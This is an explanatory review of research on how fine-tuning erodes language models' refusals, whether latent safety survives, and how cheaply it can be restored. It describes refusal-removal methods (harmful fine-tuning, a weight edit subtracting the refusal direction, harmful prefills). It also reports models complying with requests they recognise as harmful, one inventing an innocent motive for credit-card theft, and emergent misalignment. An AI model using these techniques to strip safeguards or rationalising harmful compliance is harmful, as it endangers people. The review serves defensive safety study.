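# Whether recoverable safety lowers the risk from language models whose safety training has eroded

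## Suppressed safety and removed safety after fine-tuning

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, but later training often weakens that behavior. A model that now answers harmful requests may still retain much of what its safety training taught, and a little retraining can bring the refusals back. Whether what the model retains lowers the harm it does is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the later training destroyed.

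### How models learn to refuse, and how they stop

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining alone does not make a model refuse many harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on a set of 330 harmful requests.

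Safety training comes next. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, it produces or compares replies, and the developer's scoring ranks refusals above harmful answers. After both kinds of training, the chat version of Llama-2 7B gave no harmful answers to the same 330 requests and began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

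Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. A company might use it to teach a general model its product catalog or house style. Each step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to make the example replies more probable. The usual training objective includes no term for preserving the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 everyday instructions with ordinary answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. General ability fell much less, with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropping from 68.6% to 55.0%. Compliance still reached 52.7% when they used the 100 examples whose updates worked against safety the least, which is evidence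 against an earlier explanation that a few outlying examples cause the damage.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a real hazard, but how far refusals fall depends on the fine-tuning method and the model. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, the same 100 examples left compliance at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), after LoRA training on 400 harmless conversations, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while a model that had only just acquired its safety through an experimental method went from 0.09 to 0.83.

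### Measuring erosion

Safety erosion is a measured fall in safe behavior after fine-tuning, and the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). The tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, a judge (normally another language model) marks each reply safe or unsafe, and

ASR = unsafe replies ÷ harmful requests sent.

Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe replies to 330 requests. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 20 ÷ 330, or 6.1%. After fine-tuning, it gives 249 unsafe replies, an ASR of 75.5%, so the erosion is about 69 percentage points. The word "attack" comes from security research, but the requests can be plain ones. The ASR also depends on which requests and which judge are used, and a model that refused everything, including harmless questions, would have an ASR of 0%.

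### A test for suppression

A model with an ASR of 75% may have had its safety either suppressed or removed. If safety is suppressed, the internal basis of the safe behavior survives but no longer determines the output. If it is removed, that basis is gone and the model has to be trained for safety again from the start. The safety that a suppressed model retains is called latent safety. It does not show in the model's behavior, but restoring it takes much less training than installing it did.

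Retraining can help show whether safety was suppressed or removed. Suppose an eroded model and a model that never had safety training both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 75%, and both are trained on the same safety examples until their ASR drops below 5%. If the eroded model needs 10 examples and the other needs 1,000, the earlier safety training has reduced the number needed by 99%, and the safety can be described as suppressed. If both need 1,000, the earlier training has made no difference, and the safety was removed for the purpose of repair.

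Researchers cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether fine-tuning suppressed its safety or removed it; they have to retrain the model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this for an ability rather than for safety. The researchers pretrained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it far faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to copy the same outputs, had no such advantage, so the head start lay in the formerly bilingual model's parameters.

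*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that when a model refuses less often, its internal representation of harm may be intact or degraded, and that refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, which need opposite remedies. If the representation is intact, developers need to repair the link between it and the model's output, but if it is degraded, they need more or better safety data.

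Real cases will usually fall between the two ends of the scale. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a model made-up facts, let it partly forget them while it learned others, and then retaught them. Relearning them took about 18% fewer training updates than learning facts the model had never seen. The earlier learning had left a trace, but the saving was far smaller than the 99% in the hypothetical example above. The result comes from isolated facts in one small model, so it is weak evidence of how large the saving would be for refusals, but it shows that retained learning can make relearning only modestly faster.

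*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to distinguish suppressed safety from removed safety. It measures how much a model already contains about a task by the length of the shortest program that, given access to the model, reaches a chosen score on the task. Applied to refusals, a model counts as suppressed if a short program is enough to reach that score, whereas a model never trained to refuse needs a longer one. The paper found no principled cutoff for what counts as short, so the border between suppression and removal is also a convention.

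The test can mislead if it omits the model that never had safety training. Guo and colleagues infer that safety survived in their eroded models partly because starting each reply with a refusal phrase lowered the attack success rate without any retraining. But Qi and colleagues did the same to pretrained Llama-2 7B, which had no safety training to preserve, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and a model can learn that pattern from pretraining alone. Quick recovery from a few safety examples is also weak evidence that safety survived until someone reports how quickly a model without safety training learns from the same examples.

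A comparison model with no safety training may also be hard to find. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, noticed that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, which suggests that they had received some safety training before their official safety training began.

### Shallow alignment

The best-known explanation of why so little training undoes refusals is shallow alignment, the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and small parts of the network. This idea grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, the claim that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects the format of its answers.

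Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities that safety-trained and pretrained models gave at each position in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied a long enough opening to a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the probabilities most at the same early positions, and six training steps raised Llama-2 7B Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

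Studies of the network's internals suggested the same conclusion. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that common safety training methods make only minimal changes to the weights it examined. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on a 2024 result that deleting a single direction from a model's output weights is enough to switch off refusals.

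*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) later explained the pattern at the level of tokens. It proved that the safety signal in standard training at a given position equals the covariance between the expected harm of the finished reply, given the tokens so far, and the change in parameters that would make the next token more probable. If the words "I cannot" already settle that a reply will be harmless, later tokens don't alter the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and training teaches nothing about safety at those positions. The proof covers methods that train on outputs and treats harm as a fixed, known score. It allows later tokens to change as a side effect, since all positions share the same parameters, but that change is unrelated to harm.

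The usual training objective thus makes safety shallow, and a different objective can avoid this. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess the request before replying, which spreads the changes from training across the whole assessment.

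The claim about small parts of the network has needed more revision. Orgad and colleagues looked for the parameters that a model uses to write harmful answers, rather than those it uses to refuse. Setting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero sharply reduced harmful answers with little damage to general ability, even in models that the researchers had made unable to refuse. In models without safety training, achieving the same reduction this way did much more damage to general ability. Across saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open research model, harmful generation became separable from general ability, independently of refusal, only with preference training. So safety training also reorganizes how a network produces harmful text, even though refusals remain easy to break. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that finding a localized refusal component in some models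 does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

Shallow alignment makes it plausible that fine-tuning suppresses safety rather than removing it, because fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response and leave the network mostly unchanged. But if safety training changed little, much of the latent safety that survives erosion may be left over from pretraining, and a model that never had safety training would have it too.

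### What can survive erosion

"Safety" covers at least three things: recognizing that a request is harmful, tending to refuse it, and having the wider values that refusal is one sign of. A model whose safety training erodes can lose some of these and keep others.

The evidence that safety survives fine-tuning is strongest for a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness pattern made models judge harmless requests harmful, while shifting them along the refusal pattern mostly produced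 refusals without changing that judgment. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely altered its internal judgment of harm, so it complied with requests it still represented as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, likewise found a readable harm signal in models that were well into a harmful answer and in models whose refusals had collapsed after fine-tuning.

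The tendency to refuse can also survive but be outweighed by the tendency to comply. Guo and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how strongly the network favored refusal words and compliance words as the first token of its reply. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and finished higher. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the eroded one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, whatever caused the change. The layer-by-layer measurements are better evidence that fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal rather than erasing it.

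Values beyond refusal are the hardest to measure. A developer who trains a model to refuse help with weapons usually also wants it to be honest and to give sound advice to people who never ask for anything dangerous, but the ASR measures neither. Emergent misalignment shows that refusal and these wider values can fail separately. It is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. Orgad and colleagues found that disabling the parameters behind harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment, whereas disabling a different small set did. A model may therefore start refusing harmful requests again while still misbehaving in other ways, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss that misbehavior.

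### Two views of latent safety

One view is that latent safety lowers risk because it makes drift easier to detect and correct. A developer can restore an eroded model's refusals with little data, and can monitor the internal signals that remain after fine-tuning for early signs that the model is becoming less safe.

The opposing view is that latent safety protects no one once a model's behavior has shifted. Someone who asks an eroded model for help with an attack gets its current answer, even if a later repair might change how it responds.

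## When latent safety can reduce harm

The claim that latent safety protects no one rests on a short argument:

1. Harm comes from what a model outputs.
2. Latent safety does not change those outputs until someone acts.
3. So while an eroded model is in use, it is as dangerous as a model with no safety left.

The conclusion covers only the time before a repair. Latent safety might still lower total harm by bringing the repair sooner.

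### Harm and outputs

The first premise is hard to dispute if "output" includes the commands an AI agent sends to other software as well as the text it writes. A signal inside the network that marks a request as harmful affects no one unless it changes what the model produces.

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't fully measure how much harm a model's outputs do, because it counts every reply as safe or unsafe, and some replies are half-answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how ordinary models refuse, found that they complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%, so nearly a fifth of the compliant replies were partial. The models also declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. Two models with the same ASR can therefore do different amounts of harm, depending on what they comply with and how completely. But this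 is no reason to think that harm comes from anything other than outputs.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Several experiments support the second premise. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that developers had fine-tuned on mathematics, science or code to reason in writing before answering. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. Yet when asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the reasoning versions labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

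In many of the harmful replies, the model invented an innocent motive for the user in its written reasoning. One model, asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses. In more than 85% of such cases, the model still recognized in its reasoning that the request was harmful, but complied anyway. Refusals returned when the researchers strengthened one model's internal signal of harmfulness partway through its reasoning. This is the kind of outside action that the premise allows for.

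Making the model begin every reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" is much simpler and can also work. Guo and colleagues did this with eroded versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version that had received 256 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one that had received about 10,000. Pretraining probably accounts for part of this effect, which appears only if the person running the model adds the phrase.

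### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

A study of edited models shows how far a model's behavior can move while an earlier change to its weights stays in place. Its authors presented it at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, and later published a fuller version. Activation steering changes a model's behavior by shifting its activations along a direction associated with some trait, and the researchers built such a shift permanently into the weights. To suppress refusals, they replaced each relevant weight matrix W with

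W′ = W − d dᵀW,

where d is a vector of length 1 that points in the "refusal direction". The term d dᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along that direction, so subtracting it stops the matrix from contributing to the refusal signal. They used this full removal on three Llama models, and a weaker version that varied by layer on Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B.

In the fuller version, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, reported that the edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. To find out whether the training had simply undone the edit, they calculated

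ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) ÷ (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix W writes along the refusal direction d. ρ is 0 if this strength is still where the edit left it and 1 if it has returned to its original level. Across all 20 runs, which also covered a second trait and a second training method, ρ stayed below 2% and averaged 0.4%. Measured over the whole matrices, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit.

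Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions. But those changes were almost at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed, so they did not restore it. Training seems to have produced another mechanism for refusal, which the researchers did not identify.

This supports the second premise by analogy. A change inside a model can remain almost intact but no longer determine what the model does, though the change in this case was an edit that had made the models less safe. The result is still a good reason not to infer safe behavior from intact internals, and Glass and colleagues advise developers to test behavior again after any further training.

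The same experiment is also evidence against the premise, because refusals came back although nobody had tried to restore them. This raises the question of how often safety returns without deliberate effort.

### Partial refusals

Eroded models rarely comply with every harmful request. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the versions of Llama 3.1 that Guo and colleagues tested complied with 60% to 86% of harmful requests and refused the rest. Because these refusals show in the models' behavior, they are not latent safety, and their benefit is already reflected in a lower attack success rate (ASR).

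The remaining refusals may not come from safety training, since pretrained Llama-2 7B, which had none, avoided harmful answers about as often. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed.

If earlier safety training were still at work, more of it should leave more refusals after the same fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1, the evidence is mixed. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was 75.4% with no extra safety examples, 85.7% with 256, and 59.6% with about 10,000. On Qwen 2.5, the version with no extra safety training was the safest, at 63.6%, compared with 72.4% with 256 examples and 67.5% with 10,000. Partial refusals reduce harm, but they are therefore weak evidence that latent safety is causing the model to refuse.

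### Recovery within a conversation

A model that has given a harmful answer sometimes goes back to refusing a few turns later. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (*Learning from Mistakes*, 2026) studied this in 597 conversations in which master's students tried to trick Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, into unsafe replies. An automatic safety classifier found at least one unsafe reply in 202 of them. In 87 of these (43%), the model later gave a safe reply, which the researchers counted as a recovery. Unsafe spells that ended in recovery lasted about two turns on average, and the safe spells that followed lasted three or four.

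These recoveries offer little protection because the user already has the unsafe answer by the time the model recovers. The definition also counts a safe reply to a harmless message as a recovery, so some recoveries may only mean that the student had stopped attacking. The classifier agreed with the organizers' labels on just 77% of conversations. Minerva's weights had not changed, so the study shows how a model behaves when it is tricked. A model whose safety training has eroded may behave differently.

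Other evidence suggests that models usually need a prompt from someone to return to good behavior. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a Llama model gradually stopped keeping to a word limit over several turns, then followed it again as soon as the researchers repeated the instruction. Conversations can also move a model away from good behavior without any attack. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' activations moved away from their usual assistant character during conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed close to it during coding and writing.

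Even a complete recovery in one conversation doesn't protect the next user, because a correction adds text to that conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested this with four models that almost never refused its prompts. When the researchers corrected the models after a bad reply, all 6,377 corrections worked within the same session. When they sent the original prompts again in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, the models failed to refuse at least 99% of the time.

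### Later training that happens to restore safety

Further training changes the weights, so any safety it accidentally restores can reach every later user. The clearest case is the edited models, which began refusing again after training on OpenOrca. Glass and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, yet refusal rates rose to between 45% and 86%, depending on the model.

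It is unclear how much of that rise came from latent safety. The data may have taught refusal directly, and the researchers did not give the same data to a model that had never learned to refuse. The unedited SOLAR model refused 60% of the harmful requests before training on OpenOrca and 79% afterward, which is some evidence that the data taught refusal. Refusal also did not recover when the researchers trained the edited models with a different method and dataset, in which a scoring model gave harmful answers low marks. The refusal rate ended at 7%.

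Harmless data alone did not restore refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. In a separate run, Llama 3.1 trained on 5,000 everyday instructions had an attack success rate of 71.2%, little better than in the run with 100, and scored just 28% on the MMLU exam.

Emergent misalignment seems easier to reverse by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when the answers came from a different field than the bad examples that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it misbehaved broadly, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterward it gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests. When a prompt resembled the original coding data, it still misbehaved 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often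 as without such a prompt. The researchers in both experiments meant to reverse the misbehavior, but a developer could easily train on similar data for other reasons.

Other results make this kind of recovery look less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that a model that had learned to give risky financial advice returned to good behavior after about 40 examples of sound advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths. Recovery can also be partial. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behavior from images received a misalignment score of 95 for a reply, and it still scored 55 on the same prompt after harmless fine-tuning.

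Long training on neutral material may neither restore nor erode a model's safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took models that had finished safety training and trained them further on about 1.9 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python code, to test whether they would drift back to the tendencies they had acquired in pretraining. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same, including in models that had been pretrained on many accounts of well-behaved AI systems and that ordinary safety training had made slightly worse.

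Later training can also do damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, that sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this more common.

The second premise therefore needs a small correction, because latent safety can return unintentionally if later training happens to reward the right behavior. But a user cannot tell whether that training will happen. Until it does, the model gives the same answers it would give without latent safety, so the no-protection argument is close to correct for the period before any repair.

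### Repair as a matter of exposure time

The argument compares two models on a given day, while the repair view concerns how long people can use an eroded model before someone repairs or withdraws it. On that view, latent safety reduces harm by shortening this period, called the exposure time.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

harmful answers = r q [ f (Td + Tr) + (1 − f) TL ]

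- r is the number of harmful requests per day.
- q is the compliance rate, the share of those requests that the model answers.
- f is the share of use that takes place on copies that someone will repair.
- Td is the number of days from release until someone detects the erosion.
- Tr is the number of days from detection until the repair is in place.
- TL is the number of days that an unrepaired copy stays in use.

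The product r q is the number of harmful answers per day, and the bracket is the average exposure time in days. Repaired copies are exposed for Td + Tr days, and unrepaired copies for TL days.

Suppose people send 200 harmful requests a day, the model complies with 30% of them, detection takes 30 days, repair takes 5, and someone repairs every copy. The model then gives 60 harmful answers a day for 35 days, or 2,100 in total. The table shows what happens if repair becomes almost instant or detection becomes twice as fast. In the last column, half the use is on copies that nobody repairs and stay in use for a year. All figures are invented for illustration.

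| Change | All copies repaired (f = 1) | Half of use on repaired copies (f = 0.5, TL = 365) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 12,000 |
| Repair takes 0.1 days instead of 5 | 1,806 (14% fewer) | 11,853 (1% fewer) |
| Detection takes 15 days instead of 30 | 1,200 (43% fewer) | 11,550 (4% fewer) |

Faster repair helps little in this example because repair is not the main delay. When every copy gets repaired, even instant repair would prevent at most Tr ÷ (Td + Tr) of the harm, which is 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. When half of the use is on copies that nobody repairs, those copies account for more than 90% of the harmful answers, so repairing the others faster hardly reduces the total. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the total to 10,020, a larger reduction than either change in the table.

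Latent safety looks more valuable when compared with safety that is gone entirely. Suppose teaching a model safety from the start would take 60 days, instead of the 5 needed to restore latent safety. With f = 1 and detection still at 30 days, the model would give 60 harmful answers a day for 90 days, or 5,400 in total. Latent safety would have prevented 3,300 of them, or 61%.

This reduction in harm depends on the operator keeping the model running during the repair. If the operator withdraws the model on the day of detection, or reverts that day to an earlier version that still refuses, exposure ends after 30 days and 1,800 harmful answers whether the safety was suppressed or removed. Latent safety then mainly shortens the time that customers go without the fine-tuned model. It could still reduce harm indirectly, since an operator who expects a quick repair may be more willing to take a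 popular model offline. If the repair is easy enough to apply before every release, even when no one has found erosion, it can also remove the detection delay.

### What a repair requires

A copy counts toward f only if someone notices the erosion, has access to the weights and wants to repair them. If each condition held for 80% of the use that met the earlier conditions, f would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

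A loss of safety can go unnoticed. A user who asks for something harmful and gets it has little reason to complain, and a company that fine-tunes a model on its product catalog will probably test it on product questions. General ability often falls much less than safety does, so an ordinary quality check may not reveal the problem.

Access to the weights depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user at once. A business that builds on a hosted model usually has to ask the provider to change it, though the business can filter replies itself. If people have downloaded the weights, the original developer can't change those copies.

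The wish to repair a model is the condition most likely to be missing where the danger is greatest. Someone who fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals will not restore them, however easy that is. People with harmful requests also have a reason to seek out such copies. If 90% of copies are repaired but the remaining 10% attract half of the harmful requests, f is 0.5, because it is based on use rather than the number of copies. Some users of a repaired copy may also switch to one that still complies, in which case the formula overstates the benefit of the repair.

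### Harms outside the formula

The formula treats the rate of harmful requests as constant, although requests may surge once people learn that a model complies. It also assumes that a repair lasts and brings compliance to zero. It counts only answers to harmful requests, so it leaves out the bad advice that an emergently misaligned model may give to people who make harmless requests.

Another problem is that it gives every harmful answer the same weight. Most may do little damage, perhaps because the user could have found the information elsewhere, but one might help someone carry out an attack that kills many people, and repairing the model later would not undo those deaths.

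If every harmful answer had the same small, independent chance p of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after N harmful answers would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the risk is about 0.21% for 2,100 answers and about 0.18% for the 1,806 that remain with near-instant repair. On this assumption, shorter exposure lowers the risk of catastrophe by about the same proportion as it lowers the number of harmful answers.

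The assumption fails if the danger comes from a few determined people. Suppose a group needs one particular answer and each attempt to get it has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the group could make all five on the day the model is released. In the example above, detection comes 30 days later, so shortening the repair from five days to a few hours would not affect that group.

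## How cheaply eroded safety can be restored

If latent safety reduces harm because models get repaired sooner, its value depends on how much work a repair takes. In the most striking result so far, researchers restored a model's refusals with one training example and about a minute of computing.

### Repair with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety training of several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model on one short exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. They repeated the exchange ten times, updating the model's parameters once each time.

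The researchers chose this exchange from 256 candidates. These were harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal that Llama-2 7B Chat had written, and none appeared in the test sets. Apart from a small term that keeps the search stable, the best candidate was the one that minimized

D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on task requests.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible replies. The first term favors a repair that makes the model treat harmful requests as the original did, and the second favors one that doesn't change how it performs the newly learned task. The same exchange worked on every open model tested, so a developer would not have to repeat the search.

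The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

After the repair, every model's attack success rate (ASR) was at or below its original level. The GPT-4.1 repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. The repair worked about as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples, leaving ASRs of 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6% on the three open models. It also worked when the harmful training data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

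The repair hardly changed task performance. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on SQL database queries and the 100 harmful examples scored 97.3 on queries before the repair and 97.1 after. The repair took one to two minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

How much safety a single example restores depends on the example. In a damaged Llama-2 7B Chat with an attack success rate of 95.2%, any one of three refusals of very general requests brought the rate down to 0.3% or less. Refusals on specific topics left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware). Using more safety examples added little safety and lowered task scores.

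The table also gives some evidence that the repair recovered old safety. The same exchange left the three open models with different ASRs, each close to the model's original rate. That match would be less expected if the exchange had taught refusal from nothing. But some models may learn to refuse more readily than others, which would explain both their original rates and their repaired ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same exchange on a model without safety training, which could have separated these explanations.

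### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that a desired reply becomes more probable. For each weight matrix, the gradient is itself a matrix G, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple components:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction of length 1, and σ gives the strength of the component. The share of the gradient that lies in the k strongest components is

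(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (the sum of all σ²).

Each weight matrix in these models has thousands of possible components, but the 20 strongest held between 86% and 95% of the safety gradient, depending on the model. A matrix with so few important components is close to low-rank.

Some of this concentration would appear with any short example, whatever it taught, because each token adds at most one component to the gradient. A more informative result is that the gradient from the single refusal overlapped strongly with the average gradient from the whole candidate set, at 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals push the parameters in nearly the same directions, so one refusal can replace hundreds. Those directions were also almost opposite to the ones in which harmful fine-tuning had pushed the parameters.

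The researchers then added the 20 strongest components directly to the weights, with no further training, and this also restored safety. When they applied the correction at less than about 0.8 times its standard strength, the model still complied with many harmful requests, and above about 1.2 times it began to refuse harmless ones.

A proof in the same paper addresses whether larger models need longer repairs. It shows that the number of training steps grows at most in proportion to

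r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × log(starting error ÷ target error),

where r is roughly the number of directions in which the error curves sharply, ℓ is a limit on how sharp that curvature is, and μ describes how reliably the error slopes toward its minimum. The number of parameters does not appear. Versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes, as the proof would suggest. The proof assumes that r is small, however, and it would apply equally to any other behavior with that property. It therefore explains why refusal is quick to teach, without showing that the damaged model had kept any.

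*Safety at One Shot* treats safety as occupying a compact region of the parameters, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety has no separate region. It cites earlier work in which freezing safety-related parameters during fine-tuning failed to keep models safe. Both findings could be right if the correction is small but the parameters it changes also affect other behavior. This would fit the refusals of harmless requests when the correction was too strong.

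### Ten examples after harmless fine-tuning

Most operators who erode a model's safety do so by accident, with harmless data, and safety can be restored in these cases too. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions raised the attack success rate (ASR) of one version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 85.7%. Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%, whereas starting each reply with a refusal phrase lowered it only to 34.9%. Ten examples were also enough for Qwen2.5 7B. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 everyday instructions.

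Guo and colleagues argue that so few examples are enough because the refusal signal is still present and the last layers merely let compliance outweigh it. Besides tracing the two signals through the network, they measured how sensitive refusals were to changes in each part of it. For a weight matrix, they computed

F = the average of g gᵀ over many requests,

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct reply. The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call sharpness, measures how strongly that probability responds to a small change in the most sensitive direction. After harmless fine-tuning, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one output matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. In the middle layers it fell.

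Part of the rise may only reflect the fact that the model had stopped refusing, because a reply's gradient tends to grow as the reply becomes less probable. But that would not explain why the middle layers changed in the opposite direction. The location of the change therefore supports the idea that fine-tuning did most of its damage near the output, where a small correction might reverse it.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for surviving safety by measuring how well six models predicted a set of harmful texts before and after fine-tuning. The errors before and after had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 for ordinary texts. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning leaves the model's handling of harmful content mostly in place. They then changed the weights to make harmful content as unlikely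 as possible while letting the error on ordinary tasks rise only slightly. The share of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original 1.4%. The correlations are only indirect evidence of latent safety, because predicting harmful text is different from refusing to write it, and a model without safety training might show the same pattern.

### A less successful replication

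Another team got much weaker results from the one-example repair. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used the same question about security checks to try to repair models they had damaged with three other sets of harmful data. The table shows how often the models replied safely to harmful requests.

| Harmful training data | Llama 3.1 8B, no repair | Llama 3.1 8B, repaired | Qwen3.5 9B, no repair | Qwen3.5 9B, repaired |
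|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 18% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 500 examples | 10% | 67% | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples | 11% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

The repair worked completely in one of six cases and did almost nothing in two. This conflicts with the claim that one example is enough to repair a model no matter how much harmful data came before, although the three datasets differed in content as well as size. Li and colleagues tested the repair as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. But an operator with a damaged model would not know the best settings either, so the results are still a good reason to check the method before relying on it.

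Their own method prepares the repair in advance. The developer copies the original model and alternates between two steps. The first damages the copy a little further with a mix of harmful and ordinary examples, and the second trains a small add-on to restore refusals in the damaged copy while preserving ordinary answers. The add-on therefore learns to repair many degrees of damage. On the same six cases, it produced 100% safe replies. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with a real task, at least 94% of replies were safe and task scores stayed within 1.7 points. An add-on trained only on the undamaged model produced just 16% safe replies.

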